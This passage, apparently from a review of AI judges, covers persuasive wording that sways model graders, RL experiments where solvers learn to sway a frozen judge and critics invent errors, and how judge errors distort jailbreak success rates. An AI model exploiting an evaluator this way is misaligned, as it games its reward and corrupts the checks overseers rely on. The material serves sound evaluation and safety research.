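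Researchers have tested model judges directly by adding persuasive wording to fixed answers. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues asked 14 model judges to score incorrect maths solutions from 0 to 5. They inserted sentences into the solutions using seven persuasive techniques, including flattery, appeals to pity and a claim that an expert had checked the work. The judges included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 mini and open models from Alibaba and Meta.

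The strongest technique was an appeal to consistency, a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. On one set of competition problems, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 3.88 to 4.19, an increase of 8%. The largest rise for GPT-4o was 4.2%.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable to persuasive wording, but their results for GPT-4o are mixed. Across 42 combinations of six problem sets and seven techniques, the wording raised the average score GPT-4o gave in 14 and lowered it in 28. Claims that most people agreed with the solution lowered the average on all six sets. The paper reports an average increase of 3.55% for appeals to consistency, but that figure includes only the cases in which scores rose, so it overstates the gain a contestant could expect.

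Small changes in scores can matter in a close contest. When Qwen 2.5 14B compared pairs of solutions, an appeal to consistency raised one side's win rate from 36% to 42%. The other side's win rate barely changed (41% to 40.5%), so nearly all the gain came from ties. Combining two persuasive techniques raised Qwen's scores by up to 10.6%. Telling it to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make persuasion more effective.

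### Apologies and other signs of safety

An apologetic tone can have a much larger effect when a judge decides which of two texts is safer. Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge may treat an apology as a sign of safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this on 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 by adding a one-sentence apology and refusal above a harmful answer.

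When the judges compared a text with its own apologetic copy, the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo instead favoured the apologetic copy, with a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 97%, as did GPT-4o, at 83%. Command R preferred the original, at −49%, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes the two Command models.

The effect was much smaller when the texts came from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's texts changed its win rate by at most 15 points. A superficial cue influences the judge most when the texts differ in little else, so tests on near-identical texts exaggerate its effect in an ordinary contest. Fake sources usually counted against a text, and rewording a text at greater length changed win rates by at most two points.

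The judges that agreed most with people were not always the ones that resisted these cues. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people if most of the safe texts in the test contain an apology.

### Plain explanations and deliberate persuasion

A plausible explanation can influence newer models as much as deliberate persuasion can. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. They kept the answers fixed and varied the explanations.

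On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, 29.7% of those with a plain explanation, and 29.9% of those with a deliberately persuasive one. Across 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical a technique was had no relation to how well it worked. For example, threats and dense information were at opposite ends of the scale for rhetoric but worked about equally well.

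The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3% with a plain explanation. To separate a greater willingness to accept answers from a change in the ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

- discrimination = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)
- threshold = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

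Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A plain explanation lowers the threshold, calculated from the average rates, from −0.46 to −0.84, which means the judges accept answers more readily. Discrimination hardly changes (0.54 to 0.61). Overall accuracy falls by less than two points, so it reflects little of the effect, as in the detective debates.

This kind of shift favours an explained answer over an unexplained one. If both contestants explain their answers, much of the shift may cancel out, but not when the judge passes or fails each entry separately.

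Two recent models were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected about ten percentage points more. Gemini's result fits the detective debates, in which its preview version resisted persuasion. GPT-5.4, which was often swayed in those debates, rejected 35.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 27.1% with a plain one. Luna's resistance may not be general, because it was more likely to accept answers with explanations on a separate set of questions.

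### What the debater and the judge already believe

A debater's persuasiveness may also depend on whether it argues for the answer it gives when asked directly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 145 mostly moral questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a student should cheat in an online exam. The researchers first asked four models each question several times and kept only those that each model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, as the judge.

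All four debaters had higher ratings when they argued for what they already believed. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without being told the debaters' views, it rated those that went against the debating model's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

The judge's own views may explain both results. When the same question came up repeatedly with different debaters, the judge chose the same answer 86% of the time in debates with alternating speeches and 84% in those with simultaneous speeches. Random choices would have matched about 61% and 58% of the time. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, but they did not measure those beliefs, and the judge may have been consistent because some answers are easier to defend.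 If the judge and the debaters tend to share moral views, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's as well, and could win more often without arguing better.

When debaters were told that the judge's character conflicted with their own view, they often chose to defend the position the judge would prefer. Without such a description, they rarely abandoned their own view. The actual judge had instructions to be objective and did not play the character, so the experiment doesn't show whether this tactic wins more debates.

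When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. Models that judge competitive debates also favour the last speaker. If the debaters speak simultaneously, neither gets an extra chance to reply, and the organiser can show the judge the speeches in both orders.

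## Training debaters against a fixed judge

In the detective-story debates, researchers chose the rhetorical techniques and had a model apply them. When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, the training reinforces whatever wins, so nobody has to choose the techniques.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes several answers to a question, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely. The judge is normally frozen (its parameters never change), so any systematic error it makes leads it to reward the same feature every time. As the model produces that feature more often, the judge makes the error more often.

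Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 problems, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. The average reward, which is the share of solutions accepted, is 0.72, and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.61. After training, the model solves only 600 problems, but it has learned to write solutions that look right, and the judge accepts 98% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.91, while accuracy falls to 60% and the judge's MCC to 0.31. A developer without an answer key would see the reward rise but could not measure the fall in accuracy or MCC.

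### Early evidence from hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had adjusted to match human verdicts.

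During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, also made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. When GPT-4o judged the same models in place of the original judge, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Some of what the consultants had learned apparently worked only on the judge used in training.

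Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's case, and 68% after reading a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from giving the judge the evidence for both sides. This result is less relevant to a judge that already has all the material but is less capable than the contestants.

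### A solver with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that situation at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Reward hacking is the general term for exploiting errors in a reward, and here it means judge hacking.

In one experiment, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The task was competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Half of the problems were used for training and half for testing. Flash Lite could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

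In the baseline, a solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct. In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides. One model plays both solver and critic and learns from both roles. It can reason privately before writing, and only its final text goes to the judge and the other player.

The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward is the fraction that accept the solution, and the critic's is the fraction that reject it. Averaging the verdicts makes the reward less noisy but does not remove systematic errors. For a solution that the judge accepts half of the time, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.50 with one verdict to 0.18 with eight.

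The lone solver's reward rose throughout training. Its accuracy peaked early and then declined, while the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed close to its peak.

The lone solver increasingly relied on unjustified shortcuts, an authoritative tone and text meant to sway the judge rather than solve the problem. One way of trying to sway the judge appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed.

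These habits carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Solvers rewarded by the judge earned nearly as much on test problems as on training problems, while the gap was much larger for solvers rewarded according to the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A contestant could therefore learn to exploit a judge on practice questions and use the same approach on new ones in a contest.

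### How large the gain was

The researchers compared the highest test accuracy that each method reached. Training on true answers served as an approximate upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered part of the gap between the first and last rows:

share recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 = 0.45.

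This 45% is a rough figure because it is the ratio of two small differences. The published intervals imply that debate's lead was between about 0.7 and 3.5 percentage points, and that the share recovered could be from about a sixth to three-quarters. Even these ranges are too narrow because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The upper limit also comes from a single training run.

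The stable accuracy after the peak matters more than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so would probably train the lone solver past its 72.6% peak without noticing.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the lone solver's learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and only half of each batch trained the solver. A lone solver trained equally slowly would also have taken longer to learn the judge's weaknesses, but the paper reports no such run. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak, though a lower learning rate can sometimes improve results by itself.

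Other changes to the procedure did not help. Hacking set in faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it assessed each solution alone, because its preferences depended on more than correctness. Requiring the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy decline faster. In preliminary runs, using critics that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than using no critic.

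### Why the critics needed a word limit

Debate produced these results only after the researchers limited the critic's speeches to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised any excess. In earlier runs without a limit, the critics wrote longer and longer speeches and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. The solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title. If the critic wins every time, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

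Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the solver has to prepare for any possible attack.

Even with the word limit, the critics rarely conceded that a solution was correct by the end of training, though they had often done so early on. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of the problem. Critics told to confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as critics told to present the strongest case against every solution. The reward also overrode instructions given to the solver. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak.

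Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very concerned about a dishonest critic, because after training a developer would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. That is reasonable when the purpose is to train a solver. But the purpose of a contest is to reach a verdict, and the result is unfair if a solver with a correct answer loses to a false objection.

Limiting speeches to 150 words may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error. The limit addresses only one bias, which is unusually visible because a developer does not need to know any of the answers to see that a critic wins almost every debate. A critic that won 60% of its debates, many of them with bad arguments, would be much harder to detect.

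### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. They then compared a solver working alone, a solver with a critic, and a solver that could answer the critic's objections.

The judge's MCC was most stable when the solver could give a rebuttal and least stable when there was no critic, and the solvers' accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly as high as in the two-speech debate under the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal did not help, apparently because the judge's performance was already stable without one.

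The rebuttal helped even though neither side argued well. Against the weakened judge, critics mostly bluffed, for example by inventing errors, and solvers answered with more forceful rhetoric. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had a reply to read. Arnesen and colleagues had found almost no benefit from rebuttals, but their judge mainly lacked evidence, which quotations could supply. The weakened judge had the full solution but couldn't reliably tell whether an objection to it was sound.

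A separate test suggests that the judge, more than the critic, limits what debate can achieve. The researchers trained critics on true answers while keeping the solver unchanged. Critics learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. This fits Elasky and colleagues' proposal that, in untrained debates, a better-informed critic helps only if the judge checks the critic's claims.

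### Better answers despite spurious objections

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, this experiment also used a weaker judge to train solvers and critics on mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critics learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking grew worse.

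A solver can keep improving even as the judge becomes too inaccurate to use as a referee, because training depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. Suppose that 90% of solutions are correct, and that the judge initially accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 91.5% of the time. After the critic learns to raise false objections, the judge accepts only 40% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 45.5%, worse than a coin toss, but a correct solution is still much more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one.

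Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own result mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family that could already solve most of the problems in its dataset, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (several hundred words), which left it some room to improve.

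Easy problems also give a critic few chances to win honestly. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct and the critic wins 33 debates, at least 28 of those wins are undeserved. In the Google DeepMind experiment, slightly more than a third of the solutions were wrong at the start, so a critic could have won just as often by pointing out real errors.

The difficulty of the problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the same hard problems, the Google DeepMind critics also took over when they could write at any length, and they invented errors when the judge was weak. The word limit and the stronger judge therefore probably contributed to the better result. The Google DeepMind team also used more capable models and adjusted all of their parameters. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

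*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds that even slight noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of learning through debate. It also finds that having debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate.

### Accuracy measured before training

A test of the judge before training measures its error rates on the answers the contestant writes at that point. Training changes those answers, and the error rates change with them.

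In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured this change on school mathematics problems. The solvers were small Qwen models, and the frozen judges saw each solution without a reference answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. The table shows the results for the smaller solver, which solved 33% of held-out problems at the start.

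| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Solver's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Training on true answers didn't detectably improve this solver's accuracy either, so the judges did not cause the lack of improvement, though they probably caused the steep declines. Even the best judge in the table became much less reliable. If a third of solutions are correct and the judge accepts 80% of those both before and after training, the share of its "correct" verdicts that are right falls from 71% to 46%.

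Testing a judge in advance is still useful. Across Wang's 12 pairings of solver and judge, judges that better separated correct from wrong solutions before training accepted fewer wrong ones by the end (the correlation between this ability and the depth of hacking was −0.69). But the middle three judges in the table started within two percentage points of each other and finished 13 points apart.

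A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two related judges whose accuracy before training was 97.9% and 93.3%. On hard problems, solvers exploited the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge was better on ordinary solutions but more likely to accept certain kinds of worthless answer, which an ordinary accuracy test would rarely include.

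Lyu and colleagues could predict which weakness a solver would exploit first by also measuring how often the solver produced each kind of worthless answer before training:

rewarded answers per step = answers per step × share of that kind × share of these that the judge accepts.

With 256 answers per step, a kind of answer that makes up 2% of the total and is accepted by the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A kind that makes up 0.3% and is accepted 90% of the time earns fewer than one. The solver will probably exploit the first kind sooner, although the judge is more likely to accept any given answer of the second kind. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the solver always started with the weakness that had the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate. It started with the one that had the highest acceptance rate in only six. However, the researchers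 had to plant these answers in the solver's earlier training, because it almost never produced them by itself. The formula can also cover only weaknesses that the tester already knows about.

A panel of judges offers limited protection. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts while suppressing its step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% were correct both before and after training. A panel of three judges from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. The effect was much smaller when the model could reason and solved most problems, since it then gave few wrong answers for a judge to accept.

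Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the contestant's. This cut its acceptance of wrong answers to 1.2%, from 71.9% when it was told only to recompute the answer. The remedy worked because the judge could solve almost all of these problems by itself, so it helps much less when the judge is weaker than the contestants.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that, with strong enough training, a model will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process prevents it. A developer can check for this by setting aside questions with known answers and, at intervals during training, testing how accurately the judge assesses the contestant's new answers to them. An organiser who receives a contestant trained by someone else should also test the judge on that contestant's answers, because any score the judge earned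 before that training was measured on different answers.

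## Deciding whether an attack on a model succeeded

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. To find out how reliable the refusals are, testers attack the model by trying to make it comply. A test can produce thousands or even millions of outputs, too many for people to read, so a model judge decides which attempts succeeded.

The main result is the attack success rate, which some researchers calculate as the share of outputs the judge flags as harmful, and others as the share of requests for which the judge flags at least one output. An attacker with a new method gains from a high rate, and the developer of the model under attack (the victim model) gains from a low one. Researchers use the rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison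 requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

### What counts as success

Studies define a successful attack differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions: the model doesn't explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt to answer, or it gives the attacker what they asked for. The same outputs can have very different success rates depending on the definition.

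People agree fairly well on whether an attack succeeded once they share a definition of success. Nine reviewers who labelled 40 outputs for Maple and colleagues had a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict. They agreed less on the two judgments behind it, whether the output treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gave practical help (0.63). A single reviewer labelled the other 819 outputs in that set, so there is no measure of agreement for those. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823 among three annotators on a separate set of 400 outputs.

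Model judges don't always apply the definition in their instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, definitions of "unsafe" that differed from the usual one. The judges mostly kept to their own standard of what is unsafe. The main tests used requests rather than outputs, but the researchers report consistent results for both.

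### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares model judges' verdicts with human labels on outputs from attacks. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and applied five methods to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B. One method was simply to make the request.

An automatic judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, screened the outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers, who had to pass a quiz, to label the other 4,272. The scale ran from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or higher counted as harmful, even if the information was wrong or unusable. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the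 verdicts.

People confirmed only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, a precision of 22%. They counted even partial compliance as harmful, so a stricter human standard can't explain the low precision. The paper swaps the two percentages, printing 78% next to the 1,437 harmful outputs and 22% next to the 5,205 harmless ones.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Accuracy varied with the attack, the victim model and the subject. When the testers simply made the request, for example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama's outputs and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

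Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

A panel of these judges would not have solved the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right only 17% of the time on outputs that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, its accuracy on those outputs would have stayed near 54%.

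The effect of subject matter also appears in newer judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges the same answers in six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts agreed across languages with an alpha of 0.80 for questions about violence, crime and similar subjects, but only 0.46 for a set that included advice in regulated fields such as finance. The answers were ordinary ones, not the results of attacks.

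### How repeated attempts collect false successes

One of the five methods, best-of-N, samples up to 10,000 outputs for each request and selects the one that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, then

chance of at least one false success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

The table shows this chance for a model that never produces a harmful output.

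| Harmless outputs wrongly flagged | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Because judges sometimes flag harmless outputs, a tester who stops at the first flagged output and records a success will report that almost any model is unsafe, given enough attempts. The error comes from selecting flagged outputs, so it can happen without anyone intending it and, unlike in training, without the contestant learning anything about the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this "implicit judge hacking". It also distorts comparisons between attacks, because a method that makes 10,000 attempts collects far more false successes than one that makes a single attempt. In one of the paper's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest after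 correction.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows the same effect in an even larger sample of 4 million outputs from a small Qwen model. A judge called Granite flagged about 174,000 of them as harmful. Based on a human audit of 500 outputs, only 14% of Granite's positives were harmful, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's and 88% of the outputs both judges flagged. Granite wrongly flagged only about 4% of the harmless outputs, but there were so many harmless outputs that its false positives outnumbered its true positives by about six to one.

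### Correcting a reported success rate

The simplest correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. Suppose that a tester stops at the first positive and reports success on 80% of requests. With a precision of 0.22, the corrected rate is

0.80 × 0.22 = 0.176, or 17.6%.

This is the expected share of requests for which the flagged output really was harmful. This estimate is only as accurate as the precision value used, which should be measured with the same judge, attack and victim model. The figure of 0.22 is an average over all the attacks and models in the study.

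*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positives for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 22% chance of being real, five of them contain at least one real success with probability

1 − 0.78⁵ = 0.71,

compared with 0.22 for one. The tester still doesn't know which of the five is real, but a person can read five outputs.

Independence is doubtful because outputs for the same request resemble each other, and a judge that misreads one will probably misread the next. *Escaping Alignment* found this kind of clustering in its audit. Among outputs that only Granite flagged, 2 of 97 were harmful on the 20 hardest requests and 11 of 90 on the others. Suppose that precision is 0.42 on half of the requests and 0.02 on the other half, for an average of 0.22. Five positives then include at least one real success 93% of the time on the first half and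 10% on the second, for an average of 52% instead of 71%. In the extreme case, where the positives on a request are either all real or all false, the chance that five include a real success is 22%, the same as for one.

Multiplying by precision also ignores harmful outputs that the judge missed. If each request has one output, then

true rate = reported rate × precision / share of harmful outputs that the judge catches.

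If the judge in the example caught only half of the harmful outputs, the true rate would be 35.2%, twice the corrected figure. With thousands of outputs per request, a false positive doesn't show that the model resisted the attack, because the judge may have missed a harmful output among the rest.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates but not its precision can use the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes as the standard tool for this purpose:

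true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

Here the false negative rate is the share of harmful outputs that the judge misses. The calculation reverses Collot and colleagues' formula for a measured success rate. It works only if the judge has the same error rates in the real test as in the check against human labels.

The MLCommons benchmark shows what happens otherwise. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests and reported that 18.65% of outputs under attack were unsafe. When they checked their panel of judges against human labels, it had wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe outputs and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. The estimator gives

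(0.1865 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.379 − 0.164) = −0.42,

which is impossible. With those error rates, even a perfectly safe set of models would have had a reported rate of 37.9%. The panel must have made fewer false positives in the benchmark than in the check, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

Maple and colleagues acknowledge that their absolute rates of unsafe outputs are imprecise. They argue that grading every model against the same reference model cancels out some of the error, though not error that differs between models. Three of the eight models had lower rates under attack than without it. The researchers can't tell whether these models resisted the attacks or failed to understand them, or whether the judges misread the outputs. They are withholding each model's results for individual types of harm until they can report margins of error.

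*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within authorised limits, corrects for the judge's errors more cautiously. It reports the uncorrected estimate as the main result and the corrected one beside it, to show how much the conclusion depends on those errors.

### Whether the judges are as bad as a coin flip

The near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was measured on an unusually hard set of outputs. StrongREJECT had already been used to remove the ones it rated safe, including most plain refusals. The remaining outputs were either harmful or harmless but rated harmful by StrongREJECT.

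Suppose that StrongREJECT flags 180 of 1,000 outputs as successful attacks. Another judge correctly classifies half of these and 98% of the other 820. Its accuracy is 50% on the flagged outputs but 89% overall. The overall figure mostly reflects the unflagged outputs, so it is a poor measure of how well the judge can tell whether a claimed success is real.

The results for the HarmBench classifier fit this explanation. Mu tested the same classifier on 400 human-labelled outputs that included refusals, and it was right 88.3% of the time, so its age can't be the main reason it did poorly in the earlier study. StrongREJECT was right 89.5% of the time on the same outputs, but Mu used a different version, which gave a recent Qwen model a scoring guide.

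Mu's second set had 330 outputs and no refusals, and only 73 were successful attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, another attack benchmark, had an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 77.9% for always answering "failed". Its precision was 64.7%, so about a third of the attacks it labelled successful had failed. JADES was the most accurate judge on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%, but the team that built it also built the first set, so the judge and that set may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as success.

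The usual way of validating a judge can overstate its precision on outputs that are less often harmful than those in the validation sample, even if its error rates don't change. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 92 of 100 outputs. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless outputs and missed 13.2% of the harmful ones. About 38 of the 100 were harmful, so the judge's precision was 92%. If only 1 in 100 outputs had been harmful, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 15%, lower than StrongREJECT's 22%.

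The other limit of the study is that nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, so it can't show how much harm the judge missed. *Escaping Alignment* suggests that judges could miss a great deal in a large sample. People checked 96 outputs that both of its judges had passed and found 3 to be harmful. If these 96 are typical, both judges missed more than 100,000 harmful outputs among the 4 million, while at least one judge caught about 29,000. The estimate is very uncertain, but even if only 1% of the passed outputs were harmful, which is near the bottom of the plausible range, the judges would have missed more than they caught.

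### Frontier judges in 2026

More capable judges still disagree about how many attacks succeed. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five recent models from different companies judged the same 6,840 attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%, and the other three between 58.3% and 66.0%. The choice of judge could therefore have more than tripled the measured success rate. Any two of the judges other than Gemini agreed on 81% to 89% of attempts.

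The study counts an attack as successful only if at least four of the five judges rate it harmful. Gemini rarely did, so most attempts needed harmful ratings from all four other judges to count as successful. The rule removes many doubtful successes, but those four judges may share a mistake that Gemini avoided.

*MultiBreak* (2026) reports a similar gap, with two newly released judges differing by about 30% in the success rates they gave for the same attacks on two small models. However, the ranking of models can be more stable than the rates. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) judged attacks on 79 models separately with a keyword search and GPT-4o mini. The keyword search found more successes, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. That is enough to separate the safest models from the least safe, though models with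 similar ranks could easily change places.

A judge that misses successes can also distort a comparison between models. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four frontier models against 1,000 randomly assembled attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers called an attack "universal" if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

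The 75% threshold makes such a count sensitive to missed successes. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful outputs and flags no harmless ones. Without correction, an attack that works 90% of the time has a measured success rate of 72% and doesn't count as universal. If the judge missed 28% of the harmful outputs from one model, even an attack that always worked on that model would fall below the threshold. Average success rates have no threshold, so they are less sensitive to such errors.

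A tester can reduce the uncertainty by having people read a random sample of outputs from each victim model and each attack. If they read 100 flagged outputs, they could measure a precision of 0.22 to within about eight percentage points, which would put the corrected rate in the earlier example between about 11% and 24%. Estimating how many harms the judge misses takes more reading, because harmful outputs are rare among those it passes. In *Escaping Alignment*, a sample of 96 passed outputs still left a plausible range of about 1% to 9% for the share that were harmful.

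## Referees in games, wargames and sport

In attack tests, the judge decides only whether an attempt succeeded. A referee in a game or sport may have four tasks: working out a result from the recorded state of play, ruling on whether a contestant broke the rules, deciding what happens next in a free-form game, and judging physical play from video. Unlike a chess result, a ruling in a free-form wargame usually has no ground truth, so a model's performance on one task is weak evidence of its performance on the others.

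### Working out a result from the record

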